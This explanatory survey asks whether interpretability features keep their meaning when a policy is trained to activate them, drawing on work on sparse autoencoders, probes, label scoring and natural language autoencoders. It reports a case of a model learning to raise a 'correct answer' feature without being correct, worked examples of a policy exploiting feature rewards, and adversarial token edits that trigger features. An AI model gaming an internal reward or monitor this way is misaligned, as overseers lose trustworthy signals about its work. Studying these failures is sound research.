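# Does a feature keep its meaning after a policy is trained to activate it?

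## Features, labels and policies

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Much of this work involves finding *features*, quantities that can be computed from the network's internal state, and giving each a *label*, a short description in ordinary language such as "the answer is correct" or "this claim is made up". Researchers use labelled features to monitor models and alter their behaviour, and more recently as a training signal. A label is an empirical claim about one network and one body of texts, and training can change both.

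Suppose a feature labelled "the answer is correct" is computed from a small language model that solves arithmetic puzzles, and its reading ranges from 0 to 1. Researchers train the model, rewarding each solution by the feature's reading, until the average reading is close to 1. The model may have learned to solve nearly every puzzle, in which case the label is as accurate as before, or it may have learned to write solutions that raise the reading without being right. The reading would look the same in both cases. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) ran this experiment in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* and found that the model had learned to raise the reading without being right.

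### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called the *activation vector* h, which later layers use. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small models, in which h has 512 or 1,024 entries.

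A single entry of h usually stands for more than one thing, and often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. A leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more quantities than h has entries by giving each quantity a *direction*, a fixed pattern across many entries. One reads off a quantity by multiplying h and its direction entry by entry and adding the results. A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so some directions in any larger set must overlap, which causes interference. The scheme works as long as few of the quantities are present at the same time.

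### Sparse autoencoders and probes

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover those directions from recorded activations. It has two steps:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a longer list z, with one number per feature. The function φ sets low values to zero, so that only a few features are on for any token. The decoder then adds up the columns of W_dec, each weighted by its feature's entry in z, to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Each column is the direction for one feature. Cunningham and colleagues fitted the weights by minimising the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the total size of z. This loss has no term for correctness, honesty or any other human concept.

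Researchers label a feature after finding it. Cunningham and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4 texts on which a feature was active and asked it to describe the feature. They then scored the description by how well it predicted the feature's activity on other texts. The descriptions included "legal terms and court case references" and "parts of individual names, especially last names".

A row of W_enc determines when a feature activates, and a column of W_dec determines what the feature adds to the activations. Cunningham and colleagues constrained the two to be the same vector, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be the one that defines it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives a more general form in which the two matrices are separate, so the equations don't guarantee that what activates a feature will match what it adds.

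A *probe* is a small classifier on h. In the simplest case it computes p = σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here someone picks the property first, collects examples with and without it, and fits w and b to tell them apart. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, for instance, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check factual claims against web searches, then trained a probe to reproduce its verdicts from the activations of a smaller model. (Their probes draw on the activations of several tokens, but the principle is the same.)

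Researchers name a probe before they train it and an SAE feature after they train the SAE, so the two labels can be wrong in different ways. An SAE feature is some regularity in the activations, and its label may describe that regularity badly. A probe's label names the property its makers wanted to detect, but the probe learns whatever pattern separates the positive examples from the negative ones in its training set, and that pattern may merely correlate with the property.

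An accurate probe shows that information can be extracted from a model's activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a network with random weights and fitted a linear readout to it. Once the network was about 100 units wide, the readout recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly, even though the network had never been trained. Their tests on real networks cover only vision models, but the mathematical argument applies to any sufficiently rich set of activations.

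Tahimic and Cheng (2025) used a hybrid method in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*. They took ready-made SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and looked for the feature that best distinguished programming problems the model went on to solve from those it failed. The SAE had learned the feature without labels, but they named it "correct" after a property they had chosen in advance, so the feature shares the probe's weakness.

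### Policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model under training is the *policy*, written π_θ(y | x): the probability that a model with weights θ writes output y in response to prompt x. A *reward* r(x, y) assigns each output a number, and training shifts probability towards outputs with higher rewards. Training on reward alone invites the policy to exploit the reward's mistakes, so the standard objective, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, subtracts a cost for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

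maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs the policy writes, of the logarithm of π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy comes to favour outputs that the reference model would rarely write. The number β sets the weight of this *KL penalty*. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one function of the penalty is to keep the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. The same reasoning applies to a feature used as a reward, because its label was checked on a particular range of texts. But the penalty is optional, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent projects that got better results with β set to zero.

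For a reward that depends only on the text, the best possible policy has a simple form:

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on β. Suppose the feature "the answer is correct" has a value of 0.90 on a right answer and 0.99 on a wrong one written in a very confident style, and the starting model writes the right answer 100 times as often as the wrong one. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 2.5, so the right answer is still about 40 times as common. With β = 0.01, it multiplies them by about 8,100, so the wrong answer becomes about 81 times as common as the right one. The feature is the same in both cases, but at the lower β a small error in its ranking, harmless on ordinary text, makes the policy produce mostly wrong answers.

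The KL penalty depends only on output probabilities. Two networks can compute the same probabilities from quite different activations, so the penalty does not directly limit how far the activations move. How much this matters depends on the *reading model*, the network whose activations are used to compute the feature. If the policy is its own reading model, a weight update can change the feature's value on the same text. Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model as the reading model. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to reward a model for writing useful training tasks, does the same and gives the reason that freezing makes the reward depend only on the generated task.

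### What "meaning" can stand for

A label such as "the answer is correct" could describe which texts activate a feature, what its activation predicts about the world, or what it does to the model's output. People seldom specify which they mean, and in simple cases they hardly need to. For example, "the apostrophe feature" is an adequate label for a feature Cunningham and colleagues found that is active mostly on apostrophes. Removing it from the activations mainly lowered the score for "s" as the next token.

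Correctness is harder, because an answer can look right and be wrong. A correctness label is mainly a prediction, so one can test it by comparing the feature's readings with how often the answers are right. When the feature reads 0.7, about 70% of the answers should be right. Prasad and colleagues checked their probes this way before using them as rewards. The feature that Tahimic and Cheng selected for correct code does much worse. They read it at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and when it signalled success, the program that followed was correct only 36% of the time. They conclude that the feature responds to formatting, but their evidence is a list of the tokens it promotes, which is more direct evidence of the feature's effect than of what activates it.

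Researchers find out what a feature does to the output by *steering*, which means raising the feature's value, or adding its direction to the activations, and seeing what the model then writes. The effect is often not what the text that activates the feature would suggest. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A label based only on the feature's inputs or only on its outputs would be incomplete. Arad and colleagues scored several thousand features in two Gemma models on their relation to the input and their effect on the output, and found that few score highly on both. One of their examples is active on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no visible effect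 on the theme of the text, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to write separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what it promotes. For 215 features of Gemma-2-2B, both descriptions passed their tests, and in 70.7% of these cases the two differed in meaning. Most of the differences are narrow. For example, one feature is active on talk of tourism and promotes the names of holiday destinations, which Liu and colleagues count as a difference. Only 7% showed no established connection, such as a feature that is active on the word "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst". But even a narrow difference can mislead. Someone looking through a catalogue for a correctness feature could easily pick one publicly labelled "Get it right",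 which is active on that phrase but promotes "first" and "attempt".

A feature that has a clear description and affects the model's predictions may affect them differently in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active feature in many contexts and compared how the model's predictions changed. They found that a feature can be interpretable and causally relevant without offering a stable direction for steering. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) therefore treats a feature's name as a claim about when the feature is active, and relies on steering to test whether the model uses the feature.

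A label can therefore hold in one respect and fail in another. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* gives a small example from robotics, with no training involved. SAE features in Octo, a robot-control model, tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers then sampled several candidate movements at each step and picked the ones with the highest feature readings. These readings were well above those of randomly chosen movements, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, no better than with random choice, while the unmodified model succeeded in all four. Four trials are very few, but they suggest that high readings were a poor guide to success once movements were selected for them. It would still be odd to call the labels simply false, because the features did track the task.

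Training a policy to activate a feature can make the feature's label inaccurate in three ways. Let M(texts, weights) be the feature's average reading, where the texts come from the policy and the weights belong to the reading model, each taken from before (old) or after (new) training. The total change over training is then the sum of two parts: M(new, new) − M(old, old) = (M(new, old) − M(old, old)) + (M(new, new) − M(new, old)). The first bracket is *text shift*, the change in readings that occurs because the policy writes different texts, measured with a fixed reading model. A policy that learns to solve more puzzles also produces text shift, so the label fails here only if the new texts raise the reading without having the property. The second bracket is *activation shift*, the change in readings of the same texts when the reading model's weights change. It is zero if the reading model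 is frozen, but Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded theirs from the latest version of the policy in each round, so both shifts were possible. The third way is a change of causal effect, in which later layers come to respond differently to the same direction, so that steering by the same amount produces different output. This may not change M, and detecting it requires steering the model both before and after training.

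## How a feature gets its label and how the label is scored

To find out whether training has made a label inaccurate, researchers need to know how accurate it was before. They can check a probe by comparing its readings with known examples of the property. An SAE may have millions of features, too many to check by hand, so researchers use language models to write and score the labels, a procedure called *automatic interpretation*. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure for neurons, the individual units of a network, and others soon applied it to SAE features.

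### Writing the label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAEs. They first ran the model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded every feature's value on every token. In a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never activated on this sample, so there were no examples from which to write their labels. On a different collection of text, closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated.

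For each remaining feature, the pipeline picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, marks the active tokens and notes how strong the activations are. A language model called the *explainer* reads the excerpts and writes a label, a short description of what they have in common. This costs about $200 for a million features. Another model, the *scorer*, receives the label and new excerpts, without the feature's values, and predicts where the feature is active. The score measures how well these predictions match the recorded values.

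The label depends heavily on which excerpts the explainer sees. Labels written only from a feature's strongest activations tend to be short and specific, and often fail to describe the weaker ones. Labels written from the whole range cover more but can become too broad to be informative. Paulo and colleagues tested labels for several hundred features, using 100 active excerpts per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. Accuracy fell as activations weakened, whichever excerpts the explainer had seen. It fell fastest for labels written from the strongest activations, so tests that use only strong activations would miss the decline.

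### What the scores measure

In *simulation*, the original scoring method, the scorer predicts the feature's strength on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. A perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 had labels that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features scored higher than neurons, though the advantage nearly vanished in the final layer. A convincing label could still predict activation poorly. Of the two labels quoted earlier, the one about personal names scored 0.33 and the one about legal terms scored 0.19.

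Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed scores that need less. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted particular excerpts, and compared these ratings with each score.

| Score | What the scoring model does | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's strength on each token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Judges whether a whole excerpt activates the feature | 0.59 |
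| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Predicts the excerpt's words with and without the label, which should help more on active excerpts | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Measures how similar the label and the excerpt are in meaning | 0.32 |

All five concern what activates a feature. To score labels on a feature's effects, Paulo and colleagues added *intervention scoring*. They steer the feature while the model writes, give the resulting text to the scorer, and measure how much more predictable the text makes the label. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on intervention scoring than others. For example, one feature makes the model write words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

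Detection treats a label as a yes-or-no claim about each text, so its errors come in two kinds. *Label precision* is the share of texts activating the feature that the label truly describes. *Recall* is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature. F1, their harmonic mean, is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An invented example shows how far these numbers can differ from a standard score. Suppose a feature labelled "the writer checks a calculation" is active on 1,000 of 100,000 passages, strongly on 100 and weakly on 900. The label fits 95 of the strong passages but only 270 of the weak ones, most of which merely contain words like "so" and "therefore". It also fits 135 passages on which the feature is inactive. Label precision is 36.5% (365 of 1,000), recall is 73% (365 of 500), and F1 is 0.49.

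Suppose the test set is half strong passages and half passages drawn at random, and the scorer applies the label without mistakes. It will be right on 95% of the strong passages and more than 99% of the random ones, because nearly all the random ones don't activate the feature and have nothing to do with calculations. Overall, it will be right about 97% of the time. The 900 weak passages make up nine tenths of the feature's activity but hardly affect the result.

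### Stricter tests of labels

The standard simulation score for neurons uses a mix of this kind. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran stricter tests on 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put them in sentences, then checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label fit that text.

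The average F1 was 0.56. Label precision was 0.50, so half of the activating text did not fit the label. (Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so they call this number recall, and they call recall as defined above precision, which was 0.64. F1 is the same either way.) A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 labels, a higher simulation score didn't go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

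Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. The simulation score came from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The score reveals the error only if "2001" appears in a random excerpt. If a share q of excerpts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or about 5q, which is half a percent when q is one in a thousand. Huang and colleagues' own test counted any activation above zero, so weak activations mattered as much as strong ones. That makes it stricter than a test of the neuron's typical behavior, but someone who plans to reward a feature's activity has reason to care about every text that activates it.

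The labels were even less accurate as descriptions of what the neurons do. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" while giving selected neurons the values they have when the year is 2000. If these neurons encode the year, the model should answer 2001. They repeated this with numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which cover 27% of all the labels. Except for numbers, neurons chosen by their labels changed the output about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones respond to the relevant words changed it far more often, so some neurons did encode the information, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

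These results are for neurons, and SAE features are usually easier to describe. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tested SAE features on a task where the relevant properties are known. GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and the answer depends on the two names and their order. For each feature, the researchers looked for the property that best matched the inputs that activate it, as measured by F1. They also tried to change the model's answer by exchanging a few features, and compared the result with that of exchanging features they built from the known names and positions.

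The SAEs contained features that matched these properties, but editing those features controlled the model less well than editing the purpose-built ones. The SAEs also split some two-valued properties into many small features with no clear interpretation. If correctness were split in the same way, a feature labelled "the answer is correct" might respond to only one kind of correct answer, and a policy rewarded for activating it would learn to produce that kind.

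Another way to test a label is to edit the text it describes. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Dugan, McDougall and colleagues did this for detectors that tell human writing from AI writing by combining SAE features, each with a label and a score. They took 500 human and 500 AI documents from a general collection, and the same numbers from a collection of peer reviews. For each active feature that contributed to a verdict, they gave Gemini the label and asked it to rewrite the document to remove only that property. If the label is right, the feature's activation should change while the others stay roughly the same.

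The edits were more selective when the labels were better. In one detector, tested on the general collection with all features included, the edits moved the targeted feature by 0.25 on a normalised scale and the others by 0.22, so they were hardly selective. When Dugan and colleagues kept only features whose labels scored above 0.7, the figures were 0.63 and 0.27. With the same filtered detector, edits to peer reviews were more selective, at 0.74 and 0.14. Dugan and colleagues also compared each feature's calculated contribution to the verdict with the change in the verdict after the edit. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for the general collection.

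This is fairly good evidence that label scores are informative, at least for the kind of label that scores well. Many of the most important features in the peer-review detector respond to a single word or a formatting habit, such as "thorough" or an opening square bracket. A model can easily tell whether a text contains "thorough", but to score the label "the answer is correct" on a hard problem, it would have to solve the problem.

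The edits also only remove properties. If removing a property lowers the feature's reading, the property helped to activate the feature in that document. But a policy rewarded for activating the feature has to raise the reading, and it might do so without adding the property, which Gemini was not asked to try.

Dugan and colleagues also point out that their score cannot detect that a label is too broad if the collection contains no counterexamples. Suppose a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello". The explainer will probably write "the word Tom", and the label will get a perfect score. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of their labels into search patterns and compared the matches with each feature's activity. About half the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

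An overly broad label causes a different problem from a label with low precision. A policy rewarded for activating the "Tom" feature would learn to write "Hello Tom". The feature's label would still be true of that text, but much vaguer than it could be. The "days of the week" label has low precision, so a policy rewarded for activating that neuron could earn its reward by writing about Philadelphia, which the label doesn't describe.

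### The same neuron on different texts

If the explainer and the scorer both use text from the same collection, a label can be wrong about all other text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BERT, an early Google language model. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer differed between collections. Among Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they were statements about historical events, many starting with a date. In a collection of novels, some described characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. All three results came from the same model, with no further training.

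Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for a common pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held top sentences or was a random control. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random controls. Across four collections of text, however, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average, so neuron 221 was not unusual. Sets for randomly chosen directions in the activation space had patterns 82% of the time, about as often as sets for neurons, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a direction means anything in particular.

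Their main explanation is geometric. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region of the activation space, and sentences with similar content lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common, but they are a different group in each collection. Some patterns did hold more widely. In any one collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs had a word that became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, but only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four collections.

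A more varied collection of text should make the illusion less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) relies on the Pile, which combines many smaller collections, and on neurons tied to predicting one particular word, which are more likely to behave consistently. It notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

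*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measures most directly whether SAE features keep their scores on different text. The researchers scored about 250 features in each of two models on text from the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and GitHub. They then calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor. Across four types of score and both models, the share ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. This instability was hard to see in the averages. In the smaller model, the mean simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across the four collections, while the scores of individual features rose and fell.

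The ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 less than chance would predict, even though both are general collections. Scores were just as unstable when van der Ben and colleagues drew a fresh sample from the same collection, so much of the variation is noise. Some of it may be real, since a feature for a programming construct ought to behave differently on Wikipedia. Because of the noise, anyone who scores a label before and after training a policy needs several samples each time. Otherwise, a change in one feature's score may mean nothing.

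Training a policy replaces the collection with whatever the policy now writes. The effect on a label can be put in a formula. Sort the texts that activate the feature into kinds, let w_k be the share that belong to kind k, and let p_k be the share of kind k that the label fits. Then:

label precision = Σ_k w_k · p_k

With a frozen reading model, the new texts change the weights w_k and may include kinds of passage that the old collection did not contain. Rewarding a feature can make its label more accurate by shifting these weights. In the invented example above, strong passages had a weight of 0.1 and a precision of 0.95, and weak passages had a weight of 0.9 and a precision of 0.30, so label precision was 36.5%. If training led the policy to write mostly strong passages, changing the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, label precision would rise to 82%.

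Training can also lower label precision. Suppose the policy discovers a new kind of passage that activates the feature strongly but never fits the label, and these make up 60% of its activating texts, with strong passages of the old kind at 30% and weak ones at 10%. Label precision is then 31.5%. The feature's average reading could be equally high in both cases, and a score computed on the old collection would be the same in both, because the collection has no passages of the new kind. OpenAI gave a similar warning when it released the first automatic labels, saying that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation and may do very poorly on unfamiliar text.

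### Labels written from the activations themselves

Several methods from 2026 describe features without collecting activating texts for each one. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues start from the feature's column of W_dec, the direction it adds to the activations. They insert this direction into a language model's activations while the model reads a fixed request for an explanation, and train the model's later layers so that it answers with the feature's label. They train on up to 48,000 features, filtered for quality, with labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. The trained model can describe features it was not trained on.

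With Gemma 3 27B, the largest model tested, a judge model found that SAEVerbalizer's label agreed with the catalogue's for 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of features in three test sets. Without the training, agreement was below 3%. Where the two labels differ, the new one is sometimes better. For example, the catalogue's label for one feature is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer's is "forever", the word on which the feature consistently peaks.

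The label comes from a fixed direction, so it does not depend on which texts someone samples. But Meng and colleagues point out that the catalogue's labels are themselves inferred from activating texts, so agreement with them does not prove that the label is correct. The direction also shows only what the feature adds to the activations, which may differ from what activates it. And because the label stays the same whatever the policy writes, it cannot be used to detect whether the policy has learned a new way to activate the feature.

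*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, describe a whole activation vector h in English instead of using a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how they work. A copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives h in place of a word and writes a few short phrases about it. A second, shortened copy, the *reconstructor*, learns to reproduce h from those phrases by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction ĥ is to h. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

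The verbalizer is therefore a policy too, and its reward does not depend directly on whether its descriptions are true. The reward also does not require readable English. The descriptions are readable because the verbalizer was first trained on summaries written by Claude, and a KL penalty keeps it close to that style.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a description lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list. If so, deleting the interpretation would not make the reconstruction worse, and replacing it with a false claim would matter only to the extent that the new wording changed ĥ.

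The Anthropic team's own test offers some support. The team deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones, so a false claim that is close to the text still earns some reward. The effects were noisy, and the test covered only claims about the text the model had been reading, not claims about its reasoning.

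One experiment by the Anthropic team provides evidence on the other side. The description of a half-finished couplet showed a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed both versions and steered the model with the difference. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the word picks out a state that affects the output, but leaves the state's exact role open. That seems right, but the steering makes the rhyming claim credible, and it can test other claims too. Their objection is strongest against descriptions that nobody has tested this way.

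Longer training does not reliably make the descriptions more truthful. The Anthropic team found that the rate of invented details stayed flat. Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that, with longer training under the standard recipe, descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. Chen instead trained the verbalizer to convey the whole range of activations compatible with a description, rather than a single best guess, which slowed the growth in unsupported details while keeping the gains in usefulness.

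Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions help an auditor discover, for example, that a hint misled a model or that the model made something up without saying so. Results on every test improved early in training, but extended training made some of them worse.

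## Inputs that activate a feature without matching its label

If the reading model is frozen, rewarding a feature can make its label less accurate only if some texts activate the feature without fitting the label. Whether such texts exist doesn't depend on the policy, so researchers can look for them before training it. They are easy to find, although the best-known experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from its success rates.

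### What one token can change

In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) asked whether texts with nearly the same meaning can get very different SAE features, and whether texts with unrelated meanings can get nearly the same ones. For the first question, they edited a text to change its features as much as possible. For the second, they edited a text until its features resembled those of an unrelated text. In most settings, the edit replaced one token or added one at the end of the text, and a search algorithm chose the token.

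The experiments cover Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with 200 pairs of texts for each setting. The texts come from collections of news headlines, film review snippets, harmful requests, and ChatGPT-written sentences about art and science. The researchers added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the features at the end, where they expected the activations to reflect the meaning of the whole sentence.

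Changing one token could replace most of a text's active features. When "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" became "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views", only 24% of the most active features stayed the same. In an earlier round of the experiments, with the two larger models and two of the collections, the average share that stayed the same ranged from 11% to 26%.

The single-feature results matter more to someone who plans to reward a feature. For each pair of texts, Li and colleagues chose ten features active on the second text but not on the first, and tried to switch them on in the first. In the earlier round, one token was enough in 56% to 64% of attempts. Switching off features active only on the first text worked more often, in 82% to 95% of attempts.

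These rates apply only to features that some other text is known to activate. When the researchers dropped that requirement and chose the features with the lowest values on the first text, no edit activated any of them. They suspect that many of these features are dead, meaning that no input activates them.

A change counts as a success if it raises the feature's value above zero. One feature was the most active on "How do traditional analog watches work" and ranked 17,812th on "Write a guide on how to anonymously cyberstalk someone". Replacing "Write" with "look" in the second prompt moved the feature to 22nd, which counts as a success. But a policy rewarded in proportion to the feature's value would gain little from a value just above zero, and the success rates don't distinguish these small values from large ones.

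There is some reason to expect low activation values. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero, as the Llama 3 8B SAE in the one-token experiments does. They paraphrased texts and found that 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff in a GPT-2 SAE dropped out, against 0.6% of those farthest from it. Only k features can stay active, so when one drops out another can replace it, even though the text's meaning is the same. If the one-token edits work in a similar way, many of the features they switched on were probably only just active.

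### Whether the edit makes the label false

Li and colleagues treat a one-token edit as a very small change in meaning. They state this as an assumption about an ideal measure of meaning, d_c, and the number of token edits between two texts, d_x:

L₁ · d_x ≤ d_c ≤ L₂ · d_x

The right-hand side limits how much one edit can change the meaning. A large L₂ easily satisfies this limit, but the argument works only if L₂ is small, and adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The left-hand side implies that texts with different wording always differ in meaning, and that the difference in meaning grows with the difference in wording. This is false of good paraphrases, which change the wording but keep the meaning.

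Some of the published examples violate the assumption. In one, the search took a request about how to commit insider trading and replaced "commit" with "Ethereum", a cryptocurrency platform. In another, the search could add three tokens to a sentence about Islamic architecture to make it produce the features of a sentence about autonomous vehicles. It added "UAV AMC algorithms". UAV is the usual abbreviation for a drone, so a feature labelled "autonomous vehicles" should activate on it. Likewise, "UITableView" is a programming term, so features for computer code should activate on it.

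To check whether the edits changed the model's interpretation of the text, the researchers had it complete the prompt with a summary and used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the summary had changed notably. The summary had not changed notably in 93% to 100% of the successful attacks, and they conclude that the edits mostly affect the SAE and not the underlying model. Not every small edit has this effect, since swapping in synonyms changed none of the single features they targeted.

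The summaries are good evidence that the gist survived, but they don't show whether a label is false. A sensible summary of a sentence about architecture leaves out three stray tokens at the end, but a feature may correctly respond to them. The SAE's only input is the model's activations, so if a feature has changed, the activations must have changed at least a little.

In the main experiments, the researchers chose features by their activity on the second text, without using labels or checking what each feature stood for. The feature in the watch example might respond to any explanation of how to do something, in which case a guide to cyberstalking would fit its label. It is unknown how many of the successful edits produced a false label.

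A small case study does use features with clear descriptions from Neuronpedia, but it changes inputs to switch them off. One feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on words like "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who had been stabbed several times and hurled a radio, replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" made the feature inactive on "hurled". The change in the sentence's meaning doesn't justify this, because the word the feature should detect is still there. This is a failure of recall, in which the label fits but the feature is inactive. Such failures wouldn't help a policy rewarded for activating a feature, though they would help one penalised for activating a feature labelled "this claim is made up".

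A feature can also fail to activate on relevant text that contains no strange tokens. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, without showing it a label. Of 1,347 features with auto-interpretation scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real activating examples, close to the 83% for other real examples.

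### Ordinary text that makes a label false

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) came much closer to testing whether a feature can be active when its label is false, because they started from a definite label. Earlier researchers had identified "reasoning features" by looking for features more active on worked solutions than on other text. Ma and colleagues used the same method to pick 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each candidate, they then inserted a few strongly activating tokens into general web text, which they treated as free of reasoning.

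Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active, including those with small increases. In the 14 main combinations, the activity of 23% to 66% of the candidates rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

Some candidate features didn't respond to inserted tokens. For a sample of these, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro guess what pattern the feature detects and write texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. A text counted as a counterexample only if its activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts. Gemini had up to ten rounds to improve its texts and found counterexamples for all 248 features tested. Many of the features responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "We are given".

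This is better evidence than the one-token edits, because the texts are readable, they activate the features strongly, and the label is plainly false. A different label, such as "phrases that introduce an explanation", might still describe many of the features accurately. The selection method also favours features of this kind. But the labels that failed are ambitious ones like reasoning or correctness, which are usually what people want a feature to represent when they use it as a reward.

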